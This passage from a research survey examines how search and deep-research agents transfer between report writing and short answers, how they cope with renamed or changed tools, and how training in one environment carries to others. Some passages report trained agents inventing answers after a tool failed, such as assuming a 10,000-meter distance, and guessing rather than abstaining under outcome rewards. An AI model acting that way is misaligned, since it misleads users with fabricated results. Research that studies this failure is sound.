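| Tongyi DeepResearch | 89.5 | 0 | 0 | 2,139 | 23.0 |
| DR Tulu | 92.4 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 1,889 | 4.3 |

WebThinker provides the clearest evidence that writing was the main problem. Its rubric coverage rose by 54 points when the software made it write a long report, with the same weights and only slightly more tool calls. Report mode may also have changed what it searched for, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

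On SQAv2, Tongyi DeepResearch covered nearly as much of the rubric as DR Tulu, but its answers had no citations, so it got zero on two of the four parts of the score. Citations account for 40.5 points of DR Tulu's 41.8-point lead on that benchmark, and for about 10 points of its 15.6-point lead in the overall average.

Search-R1 covered only 9.7% of the rubric. Shao and colleagues did not grade the documents it found, so we can't tell directly whether it searched badly. But the untrained Qwen3-8B covered 69.2% after a single search that returned ten snippets, so finding enough material for a decent score doesn't take much searching. Search-R1's main problem was probably that it wrote too little, and its older starting model may also have held it back.

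These benchmarks are a weak test of evidence gathering. DR Tulu's scores typically leveled off at about five tool calls, far fewer than long browsing tasks require. Broader reports may expose more search failures. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how many research directions a report covers and how deeply it follows each one, and the best of 16 agents scored only 57.04%. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), DeepResearch Bench II separates recall of information from analysis and presentation. This should make failures easier to locate.

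An agent can also find the right documents and fail to combine them. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) found that deep-research models generally did worse than the models they started from on three tests of understanding long texts. Their training may therefore have weakened a skill that reports need. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) trains one model to search and separately trains a second to plan and write the report from the first model's search history.

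### Short questions with long explanations

Training on short-answer questions can still produce long answers. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Tongyi DeepResearch on example rollouts for short-answer questions only. The agent learned to divide a question into parts and give them to copies of itself. The harness required the examples to end with a full explanation with citations, not just a name or a date.

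The resulting agent averaged 64.2 on the same four report benchmarks, compared with 50.0 for Tongyi DeepResearch and 65.6 for DR Tulu. Its largest gain was on SQAv2, from 46.5 to 79.2. Rubric coverage and relevance contribute at most 50 points to that score, so citations must account for at least 29 points of both the new score and the 33-point gain.

The average gain on the other three benchmarks was 8 points. Some of that gain may not come from training, because Lan and colleagues reused Shao and colleagues' published scores for Tongyi DeepResearch and tested their own agent on only 200 questions each from HealthBench and ResearchQA.

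Shao and colleagues found the opposite. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only on their short-answer examples, it did substantially worse on all the report benchmarks than with the full mixture. The results probably differ because the examples from Lan and colleagues showed the agent writing up its evidence. Both experiments used imitation, though. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward would give the agent no credit for the explanation, so it might not have the same effect.

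### From reports back to short answers

The evidence for transfer from reports to short answers is stronger, because two groups each tested an agent before and after reinforcement learning on long-form questions alone. Li and colleagues also started from Qwen3-8B, but they trained their agent, RubricEM, to plan, research, review and answer in four marked stages. During planning, it writes a checklist of what the report should contain. A judge scores each stage, and earlier stages also get credit for the quality of later ones. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning, including on WebWalkerQA, another web-search benchmark.

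| Benchmark | DR Tulu, before | DR Tulu, after | RubricEM, before | RubricEM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 75.5 | 75.9 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.5 | 68.9 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| WebWalkerQA | 31.9 | 39.0 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| DeepSearchQA | – | – | 37.0 | 53.0 |

Both agents improved on every test, although the gains on SimpleQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are so small that they could be noise. The largest gain was RubricEM's 16 points on DeepSearchQA, which mostly requires complete lists. An agent that stops at the first plausible answer does badly on both lists and reports, so learning to cover a topic fully may have helped with both. However, Li and colleagues also tested DR Tulu on DeepSearchQA, where its score rose only from 5.3 to 8.3, so training on reports does not always help this much.

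Both agents had also seen short-answer examples during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on reports therefore improved agents that could already give short answers, and might work less well without that preparation. When Shao and colleagues left the short-answer examples out of fine-tuning, report scores hardly changed but 2WikiMultiHopQA scores fell noticeably.

Neither group reports the reverse experiment, in which the same fine-tuned model would be trained with reinforcement learning on short-answer questions alone and then tested on reports. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that training on single answers does not generalize to the full range of research tasks, and they train on both short-answer questions and reports. Their 35-billion-parameter agent scored 64.6% on BrowseComp and 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench. These results show that one agent can learn both tasks, but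 not how much training on one helps with the other.

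## When the search tool's name, format or description changes

Changing only a tool's name, format or description can show whether a search agent has learned what the tool does or just how to write one particular call.

### Two ways to make the right call

Suppose the prompt lists a tool named "search" and describes it as returning encyclopedia passages that match a query. When asked about the singer behind the fragrance Curious, the trained agent calls "search" with the fragrance's name. It may have used the description to work out which tool finds facts, or it may have repeated a call that came before thousands of rewarded answers in training, regardless of the description. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) point out in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that both routes earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor reading the description.

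Suppose the developer renames the tool from "search" to "find" and keeps the description. An agent that relies on the description calls "find", while one that has memorized the call still writes "search" and gets an error from the harness. Renaming the tool "z1" makes the test harder, because an agent that ignores descriptions could guess what "find" does from its name but not what "z1" does.

A changed description can cause a less visible failure. If "search" now covers only the user's email and a new tool covers the encyclopedia, an agent that relies on the familiar name will search the email for encyclopedia facts. It gets no error message and may conclude that there is no answer.

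### Renamed actions after imitation training

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, built a test of this kind, called PIPE, from 16 existing environments. Their software replaces the name of each action in the text that the agent reads, then translates the agent's calls back before the environment carries them out. The tasks, descriptions and effects of the actions stay the same. One version uses synonyms and another uses meaningless codes such as z1. In both, an agent that uses an old name gets an error. The measure is a difference between two scores:

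gap = score with original names − score with new names

A large gap suggests that the agent depends on the original names. (The paper's results tables average the two renamed versions and reverse the sign.)

The largest gaps came from AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models fine-tuned on example rollouts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has only two actions, "search" and "click". AgentLM-14B scored 61.2 with these names, 4.44 with "query" and "select", and 3.08 with "z1" and "z2". GPT-3.5, which had no such fine-tuning, scored 46.0 with the original names and more than 50 with either replacement, so the new names do not make the task harder for every model. But GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with "z1" and "z2", so fine-tuning on example rollouts is not the only possible cause of a large drop.

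All the fine-tuned agents in this study learned by imitating example rollouts. Gu and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so AgentLM's collapse is not evidence that agents like Search-R1 would collapse too.

Imitation does not always produce such fragile agents either. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on rollouts from AgentGym, a collection of environments with its own version of WebShop, and tested the model before and after fine-tuning. SciWorld simulates science experiments and ALFWorld simulates household tasks. The scores for new names are averages of the synonym and code versions.

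| Environment | Untrained, original names | Trained, original names | Gain | Untrained, new names | Trained, new names | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 10.8 | 86.4 | 75.6 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 68.6 |
| SciWorld | 60.1 | 86.2 | 26.1 | 53.0 | 63.3 | 10.3 |
| ALFWorld | 46.0 | 51.0 | 5.0 | 49.5 | 37.0 | −12.5 |

Most of the gain in WebShop remained after the names changed. In SciWorld less than half remained, and in ALFWorld the trained agent did worse with new names than the untrained one. Gu and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to memorize names when it has to learn many actions from limited examples. SciWorld has 26 renamed actions, ALFWorld 13 and WebShop two. If they are right, search agents should be less likely to memorize names, because they usually have only one or two tools. But AgentLM's performance collapsed in WebShop, so having few tools does not guarantee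 that an agent will adapt.

Agents often kept using old action names despite error messages. In one WebShop attempt, an agent kept writing "click" even though the environment specified "press". In SciWorld, the trained Qwen3-8B used old names 3.7 times per task when they were replaced with synonyms and 6.7 times when they were replaced with codes, while the untrained model almost never used them.

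A second measure, interface reliance, shows which name an agent prefers when both are available. The prompt lists every action under its original name and a synonym, and either one works:

interface reliance = exp(average over tasks of log((original-name calls + 1) / (synonym calls + 1)))

A value of 1 means the agent has no preference, and a value of 3 means it uses the original name about three times as often as the synonym. If an agent makes five calls with the original name and one with the synonym on one task, and the reverse on another, the ratios are 3 and 1/3 and the reliance is 1. Averaging logarithms keeps a few long tasks from dominating the result.

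Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's reliance in SciWorld from 0.53 to 2.65. AgentLM-70B's reliance in WebShop was only 0.93, yet its score there fell from 50.2 to 2.3 when synonyms replaced the original names, and to 0 when codes replaced them. An agent can therefore show no preference between original and new names when it has both, and still fail when it has only the new ones.

A model can also become more dependent on the original interface while its score on that interface rises. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B after each of eight passes through a training set of database tasks. Early training raised the score with the original names but lowered it with new ones. Later passes narrowed this gap. In a similar experiment on SciWorld, the gap remained throughout.

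### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and another with GRPO. The tasks use 12 tools that look up places in Beijing. To find a location from a phone number, for example, the agent first looks up the place's name, then uses the name to look up the coordinates. Random strings replace the real names, so the agent cannot answer from memory. These chains of up to six steps resemble multi-hop questions, but each tool returns an exact record, so the agent does not have to write good queries or judge sources.

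Lv and colleagues then changed the tools on 880 test questions. The table shows the percentage answered correctly at the end of training. The scores are averages of three tests that each changed one tool, except in the rows for no change and a different result format.

| Change at test time | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonym as the tool's name | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
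| Random code as the tool's name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name with a different function | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Different result format | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Error, with a working duplicate available | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Error that names a replacement tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Error that gives a new parameter value | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |

Random codes lowered the RL agent's score by about 5 points and the SFT agent's by 17. Changing the result format hardly affected either agent's score. The losses on questions that needed the changed tool must have been larger than these averages, because many questions did not use it. For instance, when the distance tool returned an error, the SFT agent's overall score fell by 24 points. Distance questions made up about 28% of the dataset, so the agent probably failed most of them.

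The RL agent also did well when Lv and colleagues turned the task into a medical one, with new questions and new names for all 12 tools but the same chains of lookups. It scored 87.8%, compared with 59.2% for the SFT agent and 26.8% for the untrained model.

To measure how quickly an agent abandons a failing call, Lv and colleagues calculate an exploration score:

exploration score = e^−(n − 1)

Here n is the number of invalid attempts. An agent scores 1 if it changes course after one failure, 0.37 after two, and 0.14 after three. Some of the SFT agent's averages are exactly zero, which the formula cannot produce, so runs in which the agent never tries the correction presumably count as zero.

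When the error named a replacement tool, the RL agent averaged 0.99, the untrained model 0.90 and the SFT agent 0.21. Reinforcement learning had therefore mostly preserved the model's existing ability, while SFT had damaged it. When the error did not suggest an alternative, the untrained model scored highest, at 0.57, against 0.37 for the RL agent and 0.08 for the SFT agent. Even reinforcement learning seems to have made the agent less likely to look for another tool on its own.

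Lv and colleagues suggest that the SFT agent ignores errors because every tool call in its demonstrations succeeds, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning loses reward if it ignores them. After they altered 30% of the demonstrations to include renamed tools, redirections and fatal errors, the SFT agent lost 4% of its normal score instead of 50% on the hardest test in which a familiar tool name had a different function. This supports the first part of their explanation, so much of the agent's weakness may come from overly clean examples rather than imitation itself.

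The RL agent lost 23 points when a familiar tool name had a new function, so it still relied partly on names. Its score fell from 91.4% to 43.6% when Lv and colleagues reversed what some tools did. For example, a tool that had turned phone numbers into names now turned names into phone numbers. Both agents often followed the order of steps they had learned, even though the new descriptions contradicted it.

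Neither agent was good at recognizing tasks that it could not solve. When a necessary tool failed and there was no substitute, the SFT agent refused to answer only 0.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model. The RL agent usually detected the failure but often invented an answer anyway. In one case, it wrote that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of 10,000 meters. Lv and colleagues blame the reward, since every training question had an answer and refusing was never rewarded. Yang, Zeng and Li saw the same problem in search agents, which abstained much less often after training with an exact-match reward.

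This comparison covers one model and one training recipe for each method. But Lv and colleagues found the same patterns when they replaced the simulated distance tool with a real driving-distance service.

### How far this applies to search agents

No published experiment seems to have renamed the search tool of an agent trained by reinforcement learning on search questions. Zhao and colleagues, who compared call formats, did not test switching between them either. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether any trained model has overfitted to one interface. Developers also have good reasons to keep the interface fixed during training. *SearchArt* (2026), for example, gives its agent the same two tools throughout, one for searching and one for reading pages, because unpredictable tools make training less stable and harder to reproduce.

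The evidence for search agents is therefore indirect. The results from Lv and colleagues suggest that an agent can still use renamed tools after reinforcement learning on chains of lookups. But their agent had a reason to read the tool descriptions because it had to choose among 12 tools, while an agent with a single search tool never has to choose. Search-R1's tags also never varied in training, and some of its versions started from base models, which may be worse at following a new description.

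Many of the best browsing agents learned partly by imitation, and FORT-Searcher learned entirely that way, so the SFT results may be a better guide to these agents than the reinforcement learning results.

A direct test would take little compute because it needs no new training. Researchers could run a search agent and its untrained version on the same questions with the same retriever, naming the tool "search", then "find", then "z1". If the trained agent's advantage shrank as the name changed, some of that advantage must have come from familiarity with the interface.

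### Varying the interface during training

One remedy is domain randomization, a method from robotics that varies the training conditions so that real conditions are less likely to be new to the agent. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ToolRL, a public recipe that uses GRPO to teach models to call tools. The researchers replaced ToolRL's roughly 4,000 clean examples with altered ones. Some had typos or reworded descriptions. Others added confusing duplicates of the right tool, or gave tools misleading names and claims about cost or speed. The researchers left out runtime errors, such as timeouts, to see whether the training would help with a problem it had not covered.

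The table shows the accuracy of four versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, calculated from the paper's clean scores and average drops. The benchmark has 199 clean tasks and 3,522 altered ones, based on reported software bugs or published studies.

| Change at test time | Untrained | SFT | Standard RL | Randomized RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Typos and rewording | 59.4 | 57.9 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
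| Confusing extra tools | 41.3 | 41.4 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| Misleading names, costs or speeds | 16.2 | 15.5 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Runtime errors | 37.1 | 2.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |

Randomized training raised accuracy under runtime errors by 9 points over standard RL, even though the randomized training included no such errors. More than half of this difference arose because standard RL had lowered the untrained model's score by 5 points. Zhou and colleagues think randomized training made the agent more persistent. In 34% of its failures after an error, the agent had given up without making a second call, compared with 47% for the standard agent.

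Most of the 12-point gain on misleading names, costs and speeds came from training on those same changes. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained only on the other kinds of change, and accuracy on misleading tools rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading tools raised it to 30.3%, so only about a third of that gain came without direct practice. Randomization did not help with confusing extra tools.

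Tajdini and colleagues argue that variety alone is not enough, because an agent can learn a separate shortcut for each version of the interface it sees. Their method also penalizes the agent for choosing differently when only the interface has changed. It first replaces every name with a neutral label, so that forecast(city, date) becomes function_01(arg_01, arg_02). It then makes a second version with new labels, a different order and an inferior near-copy of each tool, such as one described as slower or deprecated. The software knows which tools match across the two versions, so it can compare how likely the model is to choose each one:

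D = sum over tools of p × log(p / q)

Here q is the probability of choosing a tool in the neutral version, and p is the probability of choosing the corresponding tool in the altered version. If the model chooses between two tools with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the neutral version but 0.6 and 0.4 in the altered one, D is about 0.31. D would be zero if the probabilities were the same in both versions. Training reduces D while the usual reward still encourages correct calls.

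Tajdini and colleagues tested this on single function calls with 13 kinds of change that were not in the training data. Many of the changes added a cheaper or faster alternative to the usual tool. The table gives average accuracy under these changes. Each row after the second adds one part of the method.

| Training and test setup | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, original names | 33.9 | 73.9 |
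| Standard RL, original names | 40.6 | 76.4 |
| Neutral labels at test time | 49.5 | 73.4 |
| Varied interfaces in training | 54.2 | 79.7 |
| Consistency penalty | 56.1 | 80.7 |

Most of the improvement came from neutral labels and varied training. The consistency penalty added only 1 to 2 points, and each figure comes from a single training run. Neutral labels lowered the larger model's score until training included them.

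Standard RL also improved both models under these changes, although it used only one interface per task. For the smaller model, it added 9.6 points with the original tools and 6.7 with the changed ones. These results show that gains from reinforcement learning can transfer across interfaces, though the tasks involved function calls rather than search questions.

The same method restored most of AgentLM-7B's score in WebShop. In Tajdini and colleagues' setup, renaming "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" had cut the score from 78.9 to 5.5. After they trained the agent to match its own original choices under neutral labels, it scored 76.0 with "find" and "press". It still scored zero when they swapped the two original names, so that each suggested the wrong action. They therefore recommend keeping software that replaces names with neutral labels before the agent sees them.

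Software can also correct calls without retraining the model. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, check each call against the current list of tools. If a call is invalid, they send the model the specific errors and ask it to try again. On 200 function-calling tasks with changed tools, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, repeating the original request raised it only from 59.0% to 61.0%. The check would catch a search agent that still wrote "search" after the tool became "find", but not one that made a valid call to the wrong tool.

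## Unseen environments, tools and office tasks

Moving to a simulated kitchen is a bigger change for a search-trained agent than having its search tool renamed, because it may have no search tool there and only its broader habits can help. Researchers have measured this kind of transfer with small models in games, a simulated shop and a simulated house. There is much less evidence on whether search training helps with office work. It consists mainly of a favorable claim without numbers and an unfavorable result that appears only in a graph.

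### One training environment, five tests

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time, then tested each agent in all five. The tasks came from AgentGym, the collection that Gu and colleagues also used.

| Environment | Task | Actions | Training tasks | Test tasks | Turn limit in training |
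|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Answer factual questions | search, answer | 4,000 | 400 | 5 |
| WebShop | Buy a product that fits a description | search, click | 3,930 | 200 | 10 |
| TextCraft | Make Minecraft items from ingredients | get, craft, inventory | 444 | 100 | 15 |
| ALFWorld | Do household chores | 13, such as open, take and heat | 2,420 | 200 | 30 |
| BabyAI | Find and move objects on a grid | 10, such as turn left and pick up | 810 | 90 | 10 |

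All training used GRPO, with eight attempts per task. In testing, every agent had up to 20 turns, and each score is an average over eight attempts per task. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so a score of 47 in WebShop does not mean the agent completed 47% of its purchases. The other three environments give credit only for complete success.

The table shows what training on SearchQA did. The last column averages the changes in the four other environments.

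| Model | SearchQA | WebShop | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 31.19 | 28.59 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | – |
| 7B, trained on SearchQA | 46.12 | 47.07 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 | 5.91 |
| 3B, untrained | 23.66 | 15.30 | 14.50 | 13.19 | 61.83 | – |
| 3B, trained on SearchQA | 41.78 | 22.97 | 22.75 | 12.13 | 65.72 | 4.69 |

These are unusually good measurements of transfer because they compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning on search questions alone. The average gain is modest, and the larger model's results vary widely between environments. It gained 18 points in WebShop, more than it gained on SearchQA itself, and 13 points in BabyAI, but less than 2 in TextCraft. In ALFWorld it lost almost 10 points, more than a third of its original score.

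### How much of the gain comes from searching

Xi and colleagues attribute the WebShop gain to the similarity between WebShop and SearchQA, which both involve searching. In their one detailed example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search bar and got many irrelevant products. It then had trouble finding the important details in the long product pages and chose an item from the wrong category. The agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details, picked out the relevant information and chose the right product. One example cannot show how often this happened, but search training would be expected to teach these habits.

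The other agents help check whether searching explains the 18-point gain on WebShop. If training in every environment produced the same gain, searching could not be the reason. The table gives each 7-billion-parameter agent's change from the untrained model.

| Trained on | SearchQA | WebShop | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +18.5 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
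| WebShop | +2.1 | +57.9 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
| TextCraft | +1.0 | +9.7 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | −1.6 | +5.7 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −1.8 | −18.3 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Agents trained in the shop and in the Minecraft game improved almost as much on BabyAI as the search agent did, so the gain has little to do with searching. All three probably learned something more basic, such as writing valid actions and keeping track of a goal over several turns.

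The WebShop gain looks more specific, because the search agent improved about twice as much as the next best agent. But in the smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, training on BabyAI raised the WebShop score by 13.1 points and training on SearchQA by only 7.7. BabyAI has no search action, so task similarity cannot be the only factor.

The search agent's gain on WebShop may also come partly from a familiar action name. SearchQA and WebShop both have an action called "search", and some agents trained by imitation fail in WebShop when that name changes. Repeating the WebShop test with the action renamed would show whether the name helped, and Gu and colleagues have already built the software for it.

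On average, training on search questions did not transfer especially well. Training on the Minecraft game gave the 7-billion-parameter model a slightly larger held-out gain than SearchQA did, with only 444 training tasks. For the smaller model, WebShop and ALFWorld both produced larger gains than SearchQA.

### The loss in household tasks

ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid action, whether the agent has misspelled a command or tried to open a drawer in another room. Xi and colleagues think this uninformative feedback, together with strict rules about valid actions, makes it hard for agents trained in other environments to do well there. That may explain why a trained agent fails to improve, but not why the search agent did worse than the untrained model, which received the same feedback.

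Something the agent learned must have interfered with its performance on ALFWorld. SearchQA training allowed at most five turns and always ended with an answer, whereas ALFWorld tasks can take many more steps and require the agent to choose among 13 actions. Training may have made the agent less likely to continue through a long series of small steps. This is only a guess, because the published failure counts do not compare this agent with its untrained version.

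The loss is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, because it also occurred in agents that had trained in another environment before SearchQA. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on all 20 ordered pairs of environments, one environment after the other. The next table, calculated from their results, shows how SearchQA training changed the scores of each kind of agent, leaving out environments in which the agent had already trained.

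| Training before SearchQA | WebShop | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +18.5 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| WebShop | – | +3.9 | −6.3 | −0.3 |
| TextCraft | +0.9 | – | −11.8 | +1.0 |
| ALFWorld | +18.7 | +7.4 | – | +5.0 |
| BabyAI | +23.5 | +1.4 | −4.1 | – |

SearchQA training lowered the ALFWorld score and raised the WebShop score in all four cases, although the WebShop gain after TextCraft was tiny. Both effects therefore seem real for this model. The BabyAI gain mostly disappeared when the agent had already trained on WebShop or TextCraft, which supports the idea that the gain came from basic skills that any of these environments can teach.

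The harm was also easy to reverse. After further training in ALFWorld, the search agent scored 94.0 there, slightly above the 92.0 of an agent trained only in ALFWorld, so search training had evidently not damaged the model's ability to learn household tasks. It still scored 42.9 on SearchQA, down from 46.1.

### Why little transfers into search

Transfer in the opposite direction was weak. No agent trained in another environment gained more than about 2 points on SearchQA. Even the WebShop agent, which had practiced searching for products, gained only 2.1 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.2 at 3 billion. The ALFWorld and BabyAI agents did slightly worse than the untrained models at both sizes.

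In one example, the search agent and the ALFWorld agent both began with a failed search. The search agent made its query more specific and eventually found the answer. The ALFWorld agent kept sending nearly the same query, got the same results and never answered the question. Agents seem to need practice on search questions to learn to revise a failed query, at least at this model size.

Training on easy tasks also helped less with hard tasks in SearchQA than in WebShop. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's scores. When they trained that model only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. In SearchQA, the same experiment raised the hard score only from 10.4 to 21.1. The reason is probably that an agent can learn most of what it needs to know about using the shop from easy purchases,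 while easy questions teach it the search tool's format but not how to find obscure facts.

They generally advise training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterward, but this did not help on SearchQA. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.8 when trained in that order, 46.1 when trained on all the questions mixed together, and 46.9 when trained on the hard ones alone. The smaller model did best with the mixture.

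Xi and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to sort the trained agents' failures into eight types. Confirmation bias, in which an agent becomes confident of an answer or a completed step and does not check it, accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting. In SearchQA, agents guessed or invented an answer in 23.8% of failures when trained there and 21.2% when trained elsewhere. Training on search questions made wrong answers less common but did not reduce the share that were guesses. In WebShop, agents trained elsewhere lost track of what they had done in 21.9% of their failures, compared with 4.3% for the agent trained there.

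The analysis does not include the untrained models, so it cannot show whether training made agents overconfident. Its findings fit the earlier evidence that outcome rewards encourage guessing, and the confirmation bias in shopping and household tasks suggests that the problem extends beyond search.

### Training in several environments

Training in a second environment usually did little damage to skills learned in the first. An agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, scored 86.3 in WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the TextCraft training. It scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly higher than the 80.9 of an agent trained only there.

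Xi and colleagues conclude that agents trained this way generally match or exceed the usual score in the second environment. SearchQA is an exception. The model scored 46.1 when it trained on SearchQA first, but only 38.8 to 44.7 when it had already trained in another environment. Training first in a shopping, household or game environment therefore didn't help the model with search questions and may have made them harder to learn.

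Training order also affected performance in environments the agent had never seen. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0, well below the untrained model's score. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with BabyAI works better because the agent moves from detailed feedback to sparse feedback.

They also trained agents on all five environments, either one after another or mixed together. The two methods produced similar scores, although agents trained in the long sequences forgot more of SearchQA and ALFWorld than of the other three. These scores show that one small model can learn all five tasks, but they aren't evidence of transfer because none of the five was held out.

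### The claim that search is a basic skill

*Iris*, whose recipe for training browsing agents appeared earlier, claims much broader transfer. Its conclusion reports that search training also helped with function calling, customer service and office tasks, which the developers had not targeted. *Iris* therefore calls search "an atomic capability", a basic skill that many kinds of agent can reuse. Its explanation is that search teaches an agent to act on incomplete information, which most kinds of work require.

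The claim covers four benchmarks:

- BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, gives a model a list of functions and checks whether it calls the right ones with the right inputs. A simple request might need one weather lookup, while a request about two cities needs two lookups at once. Version 3 added conversations with several turns, and version 4 added web search and memory tasks.
- τ-bench puts the agent in a customer service conversation. If a customer wants to return a jacket, the agent has to find the order, apply the shop's return policy and make the right change in the database. A language model plays the customer.
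- OfficeQA asks questions about a large archive of US Treasury documents. The agent has to find the right tables and often calculate something from them.
- APEX sets tasks from professional jobs such as banking, consulting and law.

Two of these benchmarks may reward search skill directly. The newest version of BFCL includes web search, and OfficeQA requires finding facts in documents. A gain on BFCL's web search tasks would be much less surprising than one on its function-calling tasks, but *Iris* does not say which benchmark versions it used or which parts improved. τ-bench is a better test of transfer, because the agent has to follow rules and change records as well as look things up.

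More seriously, *Iris* reports no scores for any of the four. It also does not identify the starting model for these tests, give a baseline, or describe the rest of the training data. Its wording is consistent with a gain of anywhere from half a point to 20 points.

The claim also differs from what Xi and colleagues tested. According to *Iris*, the gains came from both its search data and the use of its search models as teachers in on-policy distillation. In that method, a student model attempts a task itself, and training shifts its choices toward those to which the teacher assigns higher probability. If the student also learned from other data, these gains would show what search adds to a broader training program, but not that an agent trained only on search questions becomes better at office work.

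The developers plan to release the weights of both Iris models. Anyone could then run Iris-mini and its starting model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on τ-bench with the same software. Comparing their scores would measure transfer from the whole search recipe, but it would not separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning or test the claim about teachers.

### DeepSeek's evidence against the claim

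*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, suggests the opposite. It compares three models on τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench), MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. Both MCP benchmarks test agents on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models access to outside software.

The first model was a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 with only supervised fine-tuning. The second was the same model after reinforcement learning on synthetic general-purpose tasks. The third was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning used only search and code environments. Training on the general tasks substantially improved performance on all three benchmarks. According to the report, restricting reinforcement learning to code and search "does not improve performance on these benchmarks".

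This result is the most direct published challenge to the idea that search skill carries over to general tool use, but it has important limits. *DeepSeek-V3.2* shows the scores only in a graph. It also does not state that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp started from the fine-tuned model in the comparison. If DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp started from a different model, the result does not compare the same model before and after training. The experimental model was also trained on search and code together, so the result cannot show the effect of search alone, and a gain from one could have hidden a loss from the other.

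The general tasks require planning that search questions may not. A language model built 1,827 small environments, each with its own database and tools, and wrote tasks that a program can check. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels, attractions or restaurants. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, both meals together must cost less than 350 yuan, each restaurant needs a rating of at least 4.0, and the afternoon attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. Different conditions apply if the hotel is cheaper. The agent has to look up facts, as in a search question, but also find a combination that satisfies every rule. On a sample of 50 of these tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solved 12% on the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%.

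DeepSeek still used search questions to train its final model. They make up about 50,000 of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks it lists, while only 4,417 are general tasks. Its developers evidently considered search worth training for its own sake, but added other tasks to improve general tool use.

The results from Xi and colleagues and DeepSeek may not conflict. The Qwen2.5 models were small and scored poorly in most environments, so almost any practice with tools could teach them basic skills. DeepSeek's much larger model had probably learned those skills before reinforcement learning began, so it had less to gain from search training. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving small and large models the same search training and the same office tasks. If it is right, a stronger model would gain less from search training than the 6 points the 7-billion-parameter model gained on average.

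*Iris* and *DeepSeek-V3.2* disagree more directly, since both discuss customer service and the Iris models are also fairly large. But *Iris* describes search data and search-trained teachers, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes reinforcement learning on search and code. Imitating a strong model's searches may teach planning and careful reading that a reward for the final answer would not. Without scores from *Iris*, we can't tell whether this explains the difference.

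### From function calls to web search

Two closely related studies measured transfer in the reverse direction, from general function calling to web search. In *From Failure to Mastery*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a training set called HardGen from 2,095 tools. They identified 1,204 tools that two small models could not use correctly, then generated questions that required combining those tools.

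The questions leave out the intermediate steps. In one, the agent has to buy air tickets between two invented cities, Rivermist and Stonebrook. The ticket tool accepts only zip codes, so the agent must look up both codes first. Multi-hop questions require similar intermediate steps, which may help explain why training on function calls could improve search.

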